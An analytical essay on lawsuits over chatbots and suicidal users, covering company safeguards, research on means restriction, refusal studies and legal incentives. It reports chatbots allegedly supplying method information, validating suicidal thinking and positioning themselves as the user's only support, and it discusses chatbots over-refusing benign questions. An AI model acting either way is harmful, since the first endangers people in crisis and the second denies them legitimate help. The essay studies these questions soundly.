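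Better age prediction might not have helped Mathias Habib. His family says ChatGPT already had his age on record, and his conversations began in January 2026, after OpenAI had introduced the parental controls and the under-18 principles. His parents would still have needed a linked account to receive an alert.

OpenAI also changed which model answers sensitive conversations. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the company would soon send some of these conversations to its reasoning models, even if the user had picked another model. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. By late October the company reported that it was rerouting sensitive chats that began with other models. Some adults complained that OpenAI was switching models without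 asking them.

Many of those complaints came from people attached to GPT-4o, the model in most of the suits. OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after they protested. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that almost everyone had moved to newer models. People who depended on GPT-4o's warmth could therefore keep using it for nearly six months after *Raine* was filed, although some of their most sensitive messages went to other models.

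OpenAI's main new safeguard for adults outside the conversation is Trusted Contact, which it began rolling out in May 2026. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that mentions self-harm and suggests checking in, but includes nothing the user wrote.

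An hour would have been fast enough to matter in some of these cases, such as Zane's, whose final exchange lasted several hours. But the feature helps only people who set it up while they are well enough to want it, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Alice told a friend who was on the way to see her not to come, so she may not have wanted a contact. The alternative, alerting someone the user never chose, could discourage adults from talking about suicide. OpenAI now relies on consent for adults and something closer to compulsion for minors.

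### How much better are the replies?

OpenAI released its first detailed figures in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, roughly the number OpenAI announced that month, that comes to:

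0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

NPR also puts the number at more than a million. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a rough estimate, because programs that search for something rare also flag people who don't fit. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless users, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the total. The count also leaves out people who give only indirect signs, and it doesn't measure whether ChatGPT raised or lowered anyone's risk.

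The company reported four measures of how the replies to such users had improved.

| What OpenAI measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | After the new safeguards and model, against before | 65 percent fewer undesired replies |
| 630 replies to hard conversations, rated by clinicians | Updated GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 52 percent fewer undesired replies |
| Over 1,000 hard test conversations, scored automatically | Updated GPT-5 against the previous GPT-5 | 91 percent compliant, up from 77 |
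| Long conversations chosen because models often fail them | No earlier score given | Over 95 percent reliable |

OpenAI counts a reply as "undesired" if it does not fully follow the company's own guide to good answers. A clumsy sentence and a set of instructions could both count, so the first three results do not measure how often ChatGPT gave out method information. OpenAI also does not give the starting rate for real conversations. A 65 percent reduction could mean going from 10 bad replies in 100 to 3.5, or from 1 in 100 to 0.35, and the difference is large when more than a million people are involved each week. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which suggests that even experts are often unsure what the right reply is.

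*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on these figures, suggests that OpenAI may in effect have trained on its own test for psychosis and mania, where the score rose from 27 to 92 percent. The suicide results are less suspicious. The automated score rose from 77 to 91 percent, so failures fell from 23 to 9 in 100, or by about 61 percent, which is close to the reduction OpenAI estimated in real conversations. Still, OpenAI wrote the guide, trained the model on it and set the test.

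In May 2026 OpenAI described a fix for one of the failures alleged in *Raine*, where ChatGPT seemed to retain information about Adam's hobbies between chats but not about his suicide attempts. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model now writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use when a later request looks harmless by itself. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time. Mathias died 23 days after asking whether he should end his life, so notes kept for less time than that might not help someone like him.

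OpenAI reports that these updates improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39 percent when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. The post doesn't give the underlying scores, but a little arithmetic puts a ceiling on the old ones. No score can exceed 100 percent, so one that rose by half must have started at 67 percent or lower:

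100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67

By the same reasoning, the score across several conversations began no higher than 72 percent. If OpenAI meant percentage points, both starting scores were lower still. Before the updates, then, ChatGPT gave the wrong kind of reply in at least a third of the hard single-conversation tests and more than a quarter of the tests across several conversations. OpenAI had reported over 95 percent reliability in long conversations months earlier, but in that test users asked for instructions, while the later tests concerned danger that became clear only gradually. The earlier figure was probably accurate for what it measured, but it was little evidence of how ChatGPT would respond to the slow decline that the families describe.

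The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. An error could lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary adult as suicidal. OpenAI says it found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats. That is somewhat reassuring, but an average over everyday chats would barely change if a mistake badly affected a few people.

Seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, its version for minors, the outside advocacy group Common Sense Media rated it an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that it failed in five key areas of the group's testing. OpenAI has begun including tests against its under-18 standards in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. It also plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI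 adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. It would be useful for that report to include starting rates for the improvements described above.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character Technologies first announced changes on 22 October 2024, the day Megan Garcia sued. It said it was adjusting its models for minors to make sensitive content less likely and adding a notice after an hour of use. It had recently introduced a pop-up that directed people to a crisis line when they typed certain phrases about suicide. In December 2024 it moved under-18s to a separate, more conservative model. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their child spent on the app and which characters they talked to. The summary did not include what was said in the conversations.

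Character.AI's earlier changes still let minors chat with the characters. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Minors could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos or playing through stories with set choices. The company also promised to introduce new age checks and fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, to research the safety of AI entertainment.

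The ban addresses the allegations in *Garcia* better than any filter would, because it stops a child from role-playing with a character for months and then being urged to "come home" to it. But the ban is only as effective as the age checks, and adults can still have open-ended chats with the same characters.

OpenAI could not copy this without shutting teenagers out of a product that many of them use for schoolwork. Semafor reports that OpenAI argues children will be less prepared for adult life if they don't practice with AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires its users to be adults.

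### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

OpenAI maintains that much of this work began before it was sued. In its August 2025 post, the company said it had planned to write about the subject after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more immediately. A week later it described the work as "already underway" and said it had started building family features and convening a council of experts earlier that year. Safe completion certainly came before *Raine*, because GPT-5 was already in use when the family sued.

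Work that began before *Raine* was filed may still have begun after someone had raised the alarm. Garcia had sued Character Technologies ten months before the filing, and Adam had died four months before it. OpenAI may also have known that the Raines' suit was coming.

The best evidence that the suit changed OpenAI's behavior is how quickly the company acted. Within a week of the suit, it published a 120-day plan and promised parental controls within a month. Within three weeks, Altman said that OpenAI might contact the authorities about a suicidal minor, although its August post had ruled out all police referrals for self-harm. Long-term planning does not easily explain such a quick reversal.

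OpenAI faced political pressure as well as litigation that month. PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT won't talk to teens about suicide any more* points out that Altman published his statement while the US Senate was holding hearings on the harms of chatbots. Bereaved parents testified there, so the hearings and the lawsuits were hardly separate influences. Character Technologies attributed its ban to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers, and did not mention the families' suits. It announced the ban six weeks after three more families had sued and one day after two senators proposed barring minors from AI companions.

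Later changes are less closely tied to the lawsuits. OpenAI was already considering alerts to a chosen contact in August 2025 but took more than eight months to launch them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), posted in February, confirmed the feature, discussed the newly coordinated California suits, and promised that the company would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". OpenAI was facing dozens of suits, so it had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

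Dated plans and staffing records from inside OpenAI would be much better evidence than these announcements of whether the lawsuit caused the changes. If OpenAI already had engineers working on parental alerts and a launch date set in the spring of 2025, the lawsuit at most sped up their release. The Raines can fairly claim to have caused the alerts if they were only an idea until the family's lawyers appeared.

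## Does refusing questions about methods protect people?

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to give anyone instructions for suicide, and the Raines want a court to require refusals that users cannot get around. Both assume that withholding method information saves lives. No known study has tested this by comparing suicide attempts or deaths under different refusal policies. Supporters of refusal instead extrapolate from research on physical access to the means of suicide, where the evidence is much better.

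### Why limiting access to means saves lives

Many people who can't use one suicide method don't turn to another, though some do. According to the systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (2021), this is because many attempts are impulsive and people are often discouraged when the means they had in mind is unavailable. A restriction can therefore prevent an attempt, delay it until the crisis has eased, or leave the person with a means they are more likely to survive. Easy access also influences which method people choose, according to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011).

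The broadest recent summary, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), combined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies in 32 countries. The largest effects came from physical barriers at places where people had died by suicide. In one high-quality review that pooled 12 studies, suicides at those places fell by about 91 percent.

That figure doesn't measure how many people went to another site instead. One review found that yearly deaths rose 44 percent at nearby sites, but the 86 percent fall at the protected sites outweighed this. Another review pooled seven studies and found no statistically significant increase at other sites. But its best estimate was a 46 percent rise, with a margin of error from a 16 percent fall to a 154 percent rise, so it is weak evidence that nobody went to another site.

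National bans on certain hazardous products are a better test because researchers can check whether the total number of suicides changed. In the higher-quality studies that Steeg and colleagues describe, overall suicide rates fell by 7 to 45 percent. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found that after such restrictions, deaths by another method rose much less than deaths involving the restricted products fell.

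Other measures had less consistent results. When countries made a common household supply safer, suicides by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and stayed level in three. Limits on the amount of a common medicine sold per purchase reduced hospital admissions by 11 to 31 percent in five of six studies, but early evidence on deaths was mixed. Gun laws may reduce suicides, though the measured effects are small and the studies have serious weaknesses.

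Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality. That rating overstates the problem, because reviews often lost marks for not registering a plan in advance, which few researchers did when the older reviews were written. A bigger problem is that nearly all the underlying studies are observational. Researchers can't randomly assign bridges or countries to go without protection, so other changes may explain part of the fall in suicides. Even so, falls in national suicide totals are hard to reconcile with the idea that people always find another method.

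### Does the evidence carry over to information?

The measures in these studies restricted physical access to suicide methods, rather than information about them. A barrier protects everyone who comes to the site, including people who have told nobody how they feel. A chatbot's refusal affects only people who ask that chatbot, and they can usually open a search engine in a few seconds. If delay is what saves lives, a refusal alone may not delay people for long.

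A cabinet also only has to be locked during a crisis, but someone who learned about a method months earlier, while calm, will still know it when a crisis comes.

On the other hand, a chatbot can tailor its answer to a person's circumstances, as ChatGPT allegedly did when it assessed Adam Raine's photograph. If practical obstacles discourage many people from an attempt, an answer that removes an obstacle may work somewhat like giving them access to a method. This is a much stronger reason to withhold tailored instructions than to withhold general facts.

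The closest thing to a direct test is a study of a bestselling manual from the early 1990s that recommended particular methods to people with terminal illnesses. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) examined suicides in New York City in the year after it appeared. Suicides by one method it described rose substantially, but suicides by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

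A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* found a similar pattern comparing 1990 with 1991, the year of publication. Suicides by one of the two recommended methods rose 30.8 percent, from 334 to 437, and suicides by the other rose 5.4 percent, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change.

The study's results seem to suggest that the manual changed how some people died but not how many, which would weaken the argument that refusing method information saves lives, but they don't rule out additional deaths. The two increases together come to only 274 deaths, at a time when about 30,000 Americans died by suicide each year. Even if all of them were additional, the national total would have risen by less than 1 percent, which ordinary variation between years could easily hide. The study also can't prove that the manual caused the shift in methods.

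A printed manual is also an imperfect stand-in for a chatbot. Readers had to buy it, every copy had the same text, and it couldn't respond when someone hesitated or encourage them to call a friend.

### What research on news and searches adds

Research on news coverage gives more reason to worry about the total number of suicides. After the actor Robin Williams died by suicide in 2014, suicides in the United States rose about 10 percent in the following months, according to *Suicides Spiked After Death of Robin Williams*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. Suicides by the same method rose 32 percent over five months, and those by all other methods rose 3 percent.

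But the coverage included much more than information about the method. For weeks, people heard about the death of someone they loved and admired, often in terms that made it seem understandable. Most of the coverage didn't follow the World Health Organization's guidelines, which warn against romanticizing a suicide as well as describing the method. The concentration of deaths in one method suggests that people imitated what they heard, but it doesn't show whether leaving out the details would have prevented those deaths. For chatbots, this research may be at least as relevant to validating suicidal thinking as to giving information about methods.

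Such findings can disappear when more years of data are added, as happened in an older dispute. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* reported that teenage suicides rose by about 7 percent after such stories between 1973 and 1979, while adult suicides rose by less than half a percent. The teenage rise was as large after general features on suicide as after news of a particular death, so details of a method are a less likely explanation. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988) extended the period to 1984 and found no significant association. From 1981 onward, teenage suicides fell after the broadcasts.

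People who search online for suicide methods may already be in danger, so a link between searches and deaths wouldn't show that the search results caused harm. Research on these searches is more useful for judging what companies offer in place of an answer. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search engine shows them its details after a search about suicide. So a chatbot that refuses and gives a phone number may leave most people without an answer or any help.

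### The case against flat refusal

A chatbot that flatly refuses a question about suicide methods offers little beyond a phone number. It treats a researcher or a novelist the same as someone planning a suicide. It also fails a woman who wants to know what to lock away because her husband has just left the hospital after an attempt.

The wife's question is the hardest for a strict rule to handle. Advice about making a home safer has to mention what is dangerous there, so it counts as method information under a broad definition. A chatbot that refused all such information would refuse the kind of help best supported by research on access to means. The chatbot can name what to secure without explaining how anyone could use it, but a rule triggered by the topic alone would block that answer too.

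Ryan McBain of the RAND research organization and colleagues found this kind of overreach in real chatbots. They wrote 30 questions related to suicide and asked mental-health clinicians to rate how likely an answer was to enable a death. They put each question 100 times to each of three chatbots, for 9,000 replies. They ran the tests in October 2024 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. They published the results in *Psychiatric Services* on the day the Raines sued.

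None of the three chatbots directly answered any of the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous. But Gemini also did not directly answer which US state has the highest suicide rate, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). ChatGPT tended not to directly answer questions about therapy, including one about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Withholding that answer probably doesn't make anyone safer.

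ChatGPT also answered 78 percent of high-risk questions directly, compared with 73 percent of low-risk ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. That is worrying, but it does not mean ChatGPT preferred dangerous questions, as some coverage implied. The companies had apparently taught their models to recognize little besides the extremes. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of this and other studies, found the same pattern more generally.

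McBain's study counted direct answers but did not measure how good any reply was. Ateev Mehrotra, one of its co-authors, could imagine cautious lawyers telling a company not to answer anything containing the word "suicide", but said in FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* that this is "not what we want".

Another objection to flat refusal is that it may hurt people at risk. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that someone who has confided in a chatbot may experience a sudden refusal as rejection, feel ashamed, and become less willing to seek help anywhere. They compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning. The idea is plausible, but their paper is a theoretical argument that draws on users' accounts, and they say the idea needs testing.

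Other evidence for this objection is also thin. For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 adolescents aged 14 to 18, some of whom said that safety restrictions had blocked conversations they needed. The interviews were about self-injury, not suicide. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of clinic patients, found that three reported worse suicidal thoughts after using chatbots, and some described replies that felt dismissive. The audit can't establish that the replies made anyone worse, and the dismissive replies may not have been refusals.

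There is better evidence that a phone number is not enough for many people. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, a study of 74 people, 49 had never called a crisis line. Those who had called rated its helpfulness at an average of 1.12 out of 5. When asked why they might not use one in future, 49 people said it wouldn't help, and 17 said they didn't want the police involved. The group was too small to show how well crisis lines work in general, but Alice Carrier had given ChatGPT much the same reasons.

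Even a rare bad reaction could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flat refusal prevents one death for every 100,000 people at risk who ask about methods, but also causes one in ten of them to stop talking. The harm would cancel the benefit if leaving the conversation raised a person's chance of dying by:

(1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so anyone who is confident that flat refusal saves lives on balance, or costs them, is guessing.

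### Withholding the method but not the conversation

Most clinicians and researchers who criticize flat refusal still want chatbots to withhold usable detail about methods. They want the chatbot to explain this without blaming the user and to keep talking. In their view, it should ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide and how immediate the danger is. It should then help them make whatever they might use harder to reach, for example by asking a friend to keep it for a while.

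Part of this comes from gatekeeper training, which teaches people without medical training to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help, and connect them with it. Persuading them often means finding out what is stopping them from accepting help.

The advice about distance has the best research support, although that research covers barriers and laws, not chatbot advice. The effect of the middle course as a whole on deaths has been tested no better than that of flat refusal. It is reasonable to prefer the middle course mainly because it still withholds tailored instructions, which is the most plausible benefit of refusal, and avoids some of refusal's likely harms.

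A chatbot that keeps talking may also give in and answer, or become a substitute for other people, as the lawsuits make obvious. Ni and Yang's proposal for gentler refusals ends by telling users that when they come back, "we can keep building" on what works for them. Many people would find that kind, but the families of Zane Shamblin and Alice Carrier would probably see it as part of the problem.

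### What happens when users turn down help

Nepal and colleagues tested this part of the middle course in September 2026 by running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history. The user never asked about methods, so the study tests how chatbots continue the conversation but not what they withhold.

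All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, and in 99.7 percent of conversations they did so in their first reply. Eight usually stopped recommending it after one refusal, while others repeated the recommendation almost every time.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Advised making means less accessible | Asked what made getting help difficult |
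|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 91.3% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 54.7% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26.0% | 97.0% | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 0.0% | 79.9% | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |

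The first column of figures is a share of conversations, and the others are shares of the replies that followed a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, so its figures are based on about 150 replies, compared with nearly 1,500 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Gemini repeated its advice to get help more than any other chatbot, but it was among the least likely to ask whether the user was safe and hardly ever did so. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety more often and repeated its advice less, although it still recommended help again in 76 percent of conversations after the user changed the subject. OpenAI's models come closest to the middle course in these figures, and they are the only ones in the table that usually suggested making the means of suicide harder to access. But GPT-6 Sol did this much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

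The chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but only 173 of those replies asked why the user was refusing it. The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. This is close to what Kristie Carrier alleges happened when her daughter said crisis lines were no good, and the study suggests that the behavior has continued beyond GPT-4o.

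In all five pairs of older and newer models, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. For OpenAI's two pairs, the average number of refusals before the chatbot stopped recommending help fell by about half. That isn't necessarily a decline in quality, because nobody knows how often a chatbot should repeat itself. A real person might find the tenth recommendation insulting, or might explain a refusal in a way the script couldn't. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that companies add to their apps.

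### Do refusal scores measure safety?

Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, tried to measure the quality of support directly. For *DistressBench* (2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Three language models then graded 25 chatbots' replies against those lists.

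The best chatbot met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria and the median one 71.4 percent, while replies that clinicians had edited or written scored 98.7 percent. Only the clinicians could see the criteria, so the comparison isn't fair. The differences between criteria are more informative. By this measure, companies have trained their models to avoid harmful content much better than they have trained them to help. The median chatbot scored 94.5 percent for avoiding harmful content but only 46 percent for de-escalation, meaning calming the crisis.

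A test that rewards refusals can be misleading because it would count every empty reply as a success. One chatbot with a safety filter returned no text in 7.5 percent of conversations. It did so in 34.2 percent of those in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide.

A study of test conversations with chatbots found that in 35.3 percent of the conversations where a chatbot fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one specific step that clinicians wanted, such as naming the right service. When the researchers checked 200 of those conversations, 94.5 percent included some route to human help. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* overstated the problem, reporting that chatbots recognized distress but offered no useful resources in about 35 percent of the test conversations.

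Conversations with several turns scored 68.5 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for single exchanges. Nearly all of the longer conversations had only three user turns, and Rein and colleagues don't claim to know why they scored lower. They also found that longer replies scored higher, so the scoring may reward thoroughness more than a person in crisis would. Their test does not show that a higher score leads to fewer deaths or attempts.

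Another 2026 study looked at requests that are harder to classify. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models now explicitly encourage suicide far less often than earlier ones did. But most still helped too readily with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. The same reply often urged the user to get support and also supplied the requested text.

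This finding is hard to turn into a rule for adults, because often only the rest of the conversation shows whether the user is a novelist or someone in danger, and models have been poor at detecting indirect signs. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes simulated 15-turn conversations in which users hinted at suicide through culturally specific references. GPT-4o mini detected the risk in 5.6 percent of its responses, GPT-4o, the model in most of the lawsuits, in 8.3 percent, and GPT-5 in 41.7 percent.

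Even with better detection, it would still be unclear what the chatbot should write next. The same paper describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly. Some prioritized safety, while others cared more about keeping the person engaged or about cultural context.

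## How does the threat of damages affect what chatbots refuse?

A company has to decide how its chatbot answers questions about suicide methods. Nobody has measured whether refusing saves lives, but the company can better guess which replies will get it sued. When a chatbot gives method information to someone who later dies by suicide, the chat log preserves the exact words, and relatives who find it can compare them with what happened. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the Raines say that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched their son's devices.

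A chatbot's refusals are logged just as its answers are, but the log of a refusal shows the chatbot declining to help. If the user feels rejected, stops confiding in anyone and dies a month later, nothing in the log connects the refusal with the death. Similarly, if a chatbot won't tell a woman what to lock away from a husband she fears is suicidal, and he later kills himself, no one is likely to trace his death to the refusal.

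### An invented example

Suppose adults ask a chatbot a million questions about suicide methods. If it answers, two of them die by suicide. If it refuses, three do, perhaps because some people in danger stop talking. The company ends up paying for 20 percent of the deaths that follow an answer and 1 percent of those that follow a refusal, at $10 million each. All of these figures are invented. The expected cost of each policy is the number of deaths, times the chance of paying, times the damages:

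answering: 2 × 0.20 × $10 million = $4 million

refusing: 3 × 0.01 × $10 million = $0.3 million

The company saves $3.7 million by refusing, and one more person dies.

If the death rates are reversed, with three deaths after answers and two after refusals, answering costs $6 million and refusing costs $0.2 million. Refusing is now both cheaper and safer, so liability encourages the safer policy.

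The company still refuses in both cases because a death after an answer is 20 times as likely to cost it money as a death after a refusal. Refusing stays cheaper until it causes more than 20 times as many deaths as answering. Damages therefore give the company a strong reason to refuse and hardly any reason to find out whether refusing helps. If it had to pay for 20 percent of deaths under either policy, refusing would cost $6 million in the first case, and the company would answer.

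Besides answering or refusing, a chatbot can withhold usable detail and keep talking to the user. But a lawyer can quote more from that reply than from a refusal with a hotline number, which contains almost nothing to quote.

### Why companies don't simply refuse

Families also sue over what a company failed to do, and a refusal is no defense to that. The Habibs allege that OpenAI alerted nobody. If such claims raised the chance of paying damages after a refusal from 1 percent to 14 percent, refusing would cost $4.2 million in the first case, slightly more than answering. But a company that answers and alerts nobody faces the same claim, so answering would cost more too. These suits are therefore more likely to push companies toward detection and alerts than toward answering. That pressure is weaker when the user is an adult, because *Nally* suggests that California courts will hesitate to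 require anyone to report an adult's private thoughts of suicide.

Another legal theory in the complaints gives companies a reason to make chatbots say less. The Raines accuse OpenAI of practicing psychology without a license, through "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy". Alice Carrier's mother makes the same accusation in Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a stalking case wants a court to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT. If courts accepted the licensing theory, even kindly asking a suicidal person what makes it hard to get help could count as unlicensed practice, so a company would be safest keeping such conversations very short.

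Refusing too much can also drive customers away. In the first case above, refusing a million questions saves $3.7 million, or $3.70 a question. If a subscription brings in $20 a month, losing a subscriber for a year costs the company $240, so refusing would lose money overall if more than about one refusal in 65 made a subscriber leave. A single refusal probably wouldn't often do that, but a chatbot that treated every sad remark as an emergency might. In October 2025, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's caution over mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without such problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025).

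### What the families want a court to order

The Raines end their complaint with a list of requests that includes no specific sum for damages. They leave that amount for trial and ask for a refund of Adam's subscription fees. Most of the list concerns changes to ChatGPT, and families of adults have copied much of it. The table compares the list with the requests in *Carrier* and *Gray*, as Courthouse News reports them in *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*.

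| Requested order | *Raine* | *Carrier* | *Gray* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded refusals | For method questions, with no way around them | Same as *Raine* | For suicide and self-harm inquiries |
| Automatic end to the conversation | When methods come up | When methods come up | When suicide or self-harm comes up |
| Alerts | To a minor's parents | None | To the user's emergency contacts |
| Age checks and parental consent | Yes | No | Not reported |
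| Warnings about psychological risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on marketing | No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | No marketing to consumers without them | No marketing as a productivity tool without them |
| Quarterly outside audits | Yes | Yes | Not reported |

The Raines asked for mandatory refusals from the start, in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), two months before they alleged that OpenAI had removed an earlier refusal rule. The request therefore doesn't depend on that allegation.

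In the body of the complaint, but not in its closing list of demands, the plaintiffs also ask that OpenAI delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors without proper safeguards. This could be their most expensive demand, because a developer can't easily remove one person's chats from a trained model and might have to train a new one.

A refusal that nobody can get around is hard to build. Training only makes a refusal likely, so a company that had to guarantee refusals would need a separate filter broad enough to catch disguised requests. That filter would also block requests from many novelists and nurses, and it might still miss some of the worst cases, as OpenAI's classifier allegedly did with Adam's last photograph. A company facing penalties for breaking a court order would probably set the filter to block too much.

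The alerts Stephanie Gray wants would cover more users than OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which adults choose to set up. An alert for everyone who expressed suicidal thoughts would mean over a million messages a week, based on OpenAI's rough estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The warnings she requests may also do less than she hopes. She says her son, Austin, already knew about Adam's death and worried that ChatGPT was manipulating him.

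The Shamblins argue that ChatGPT was defective partly because safer designs were feasible, including "true refusal/termination for self-harm content" (McGuireWoods, 2025). If OpenAI later adopts a similar design, the family will want a jury to hear about it.

### Can a safety improvement count against the company?

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an event to prove negligence or "culpable conduct". According to Advocate's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence*, the rule aims to avoid discouraging landowners and shopkeepers from making their property safer after an accident.

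The Supreme Court of California limited the rule in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in a vehicle called a Scout when it plunged 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed its aluminum gearbox. The jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000.

Justice Mosk upheld the verdict. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so he thought the words of section 1151 did not apply. He also thought the policy behind the rule made little sense for mass producers, because a company that sells tens of thousands of vehicles will not leave a dangerous part in place and invite "innumerable additional lawsuits" just to keep one jury from hearing about the repair.

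Justice Clark dissented, pointing out that carmakers alter hundreds of features every year, often to cut costs or increase sales, so a change is not an admission that the old design was defective. Jurors who hear about only one change may still treat it as an admission. His objection applies well to chatbots. OpenAI revises its models constantly, and a new version may answer questions about suicide differently because engineers were improving something else.

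Under *Ault*, the Raines could probably tell a jury about OpenAI's parental alerts and safety summaries to support their claim that ChatGPT was defective. They generally could not use the same evidence to prove negligence, although Mosk noted that some courts had allowed it in negligence cases to show that an improvement was feasible. The judge might have to tell jurors to consider the alerts for the defect claim but not for the negligence claim, which would be hard to do. If Judge Schulman decided that ChatGPT is not a product, the Raines could not use the evidence to show a defect.

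Federal courts follow a different rule. Since a 1997 amendment, they have excluded evidence of later safety measures in strict liability cases too, as *Strict Liability Cases* explains. The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, one in federal court and the other in state court, could therefore get opposite rulings on the same evidence.

Section 1151 may not matter in some of the newer suits, because it covers only measures taken after the event. OpenAI had introduced parental alerts and updated GPT-5's handling of distress by early October 2025. Austin Gray died on 2 November 2025, and Mathias Habib died the following April. Their families can cite those changes, even in their negligence claims, to argue that OpenAI already knew how to do better, so each improvement raises the standard for later cases.

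So far, OpenAI has behaved much as Mosk predicted and kept making changes, although families may use them as evidence.

### When a flag becomes proof of knowledge

The Raines argue that OpenAI's moderation flags gave the company "actual knowledge" of the danger, and Kristie Carrier uses almost the same words. If a jury agreed, the flags would support the failure-to-warn and negligence claims, as well as punitive damages. A family can argue that a company showed conscious disregard for its users' safety if it recorded a danger and did nothing.

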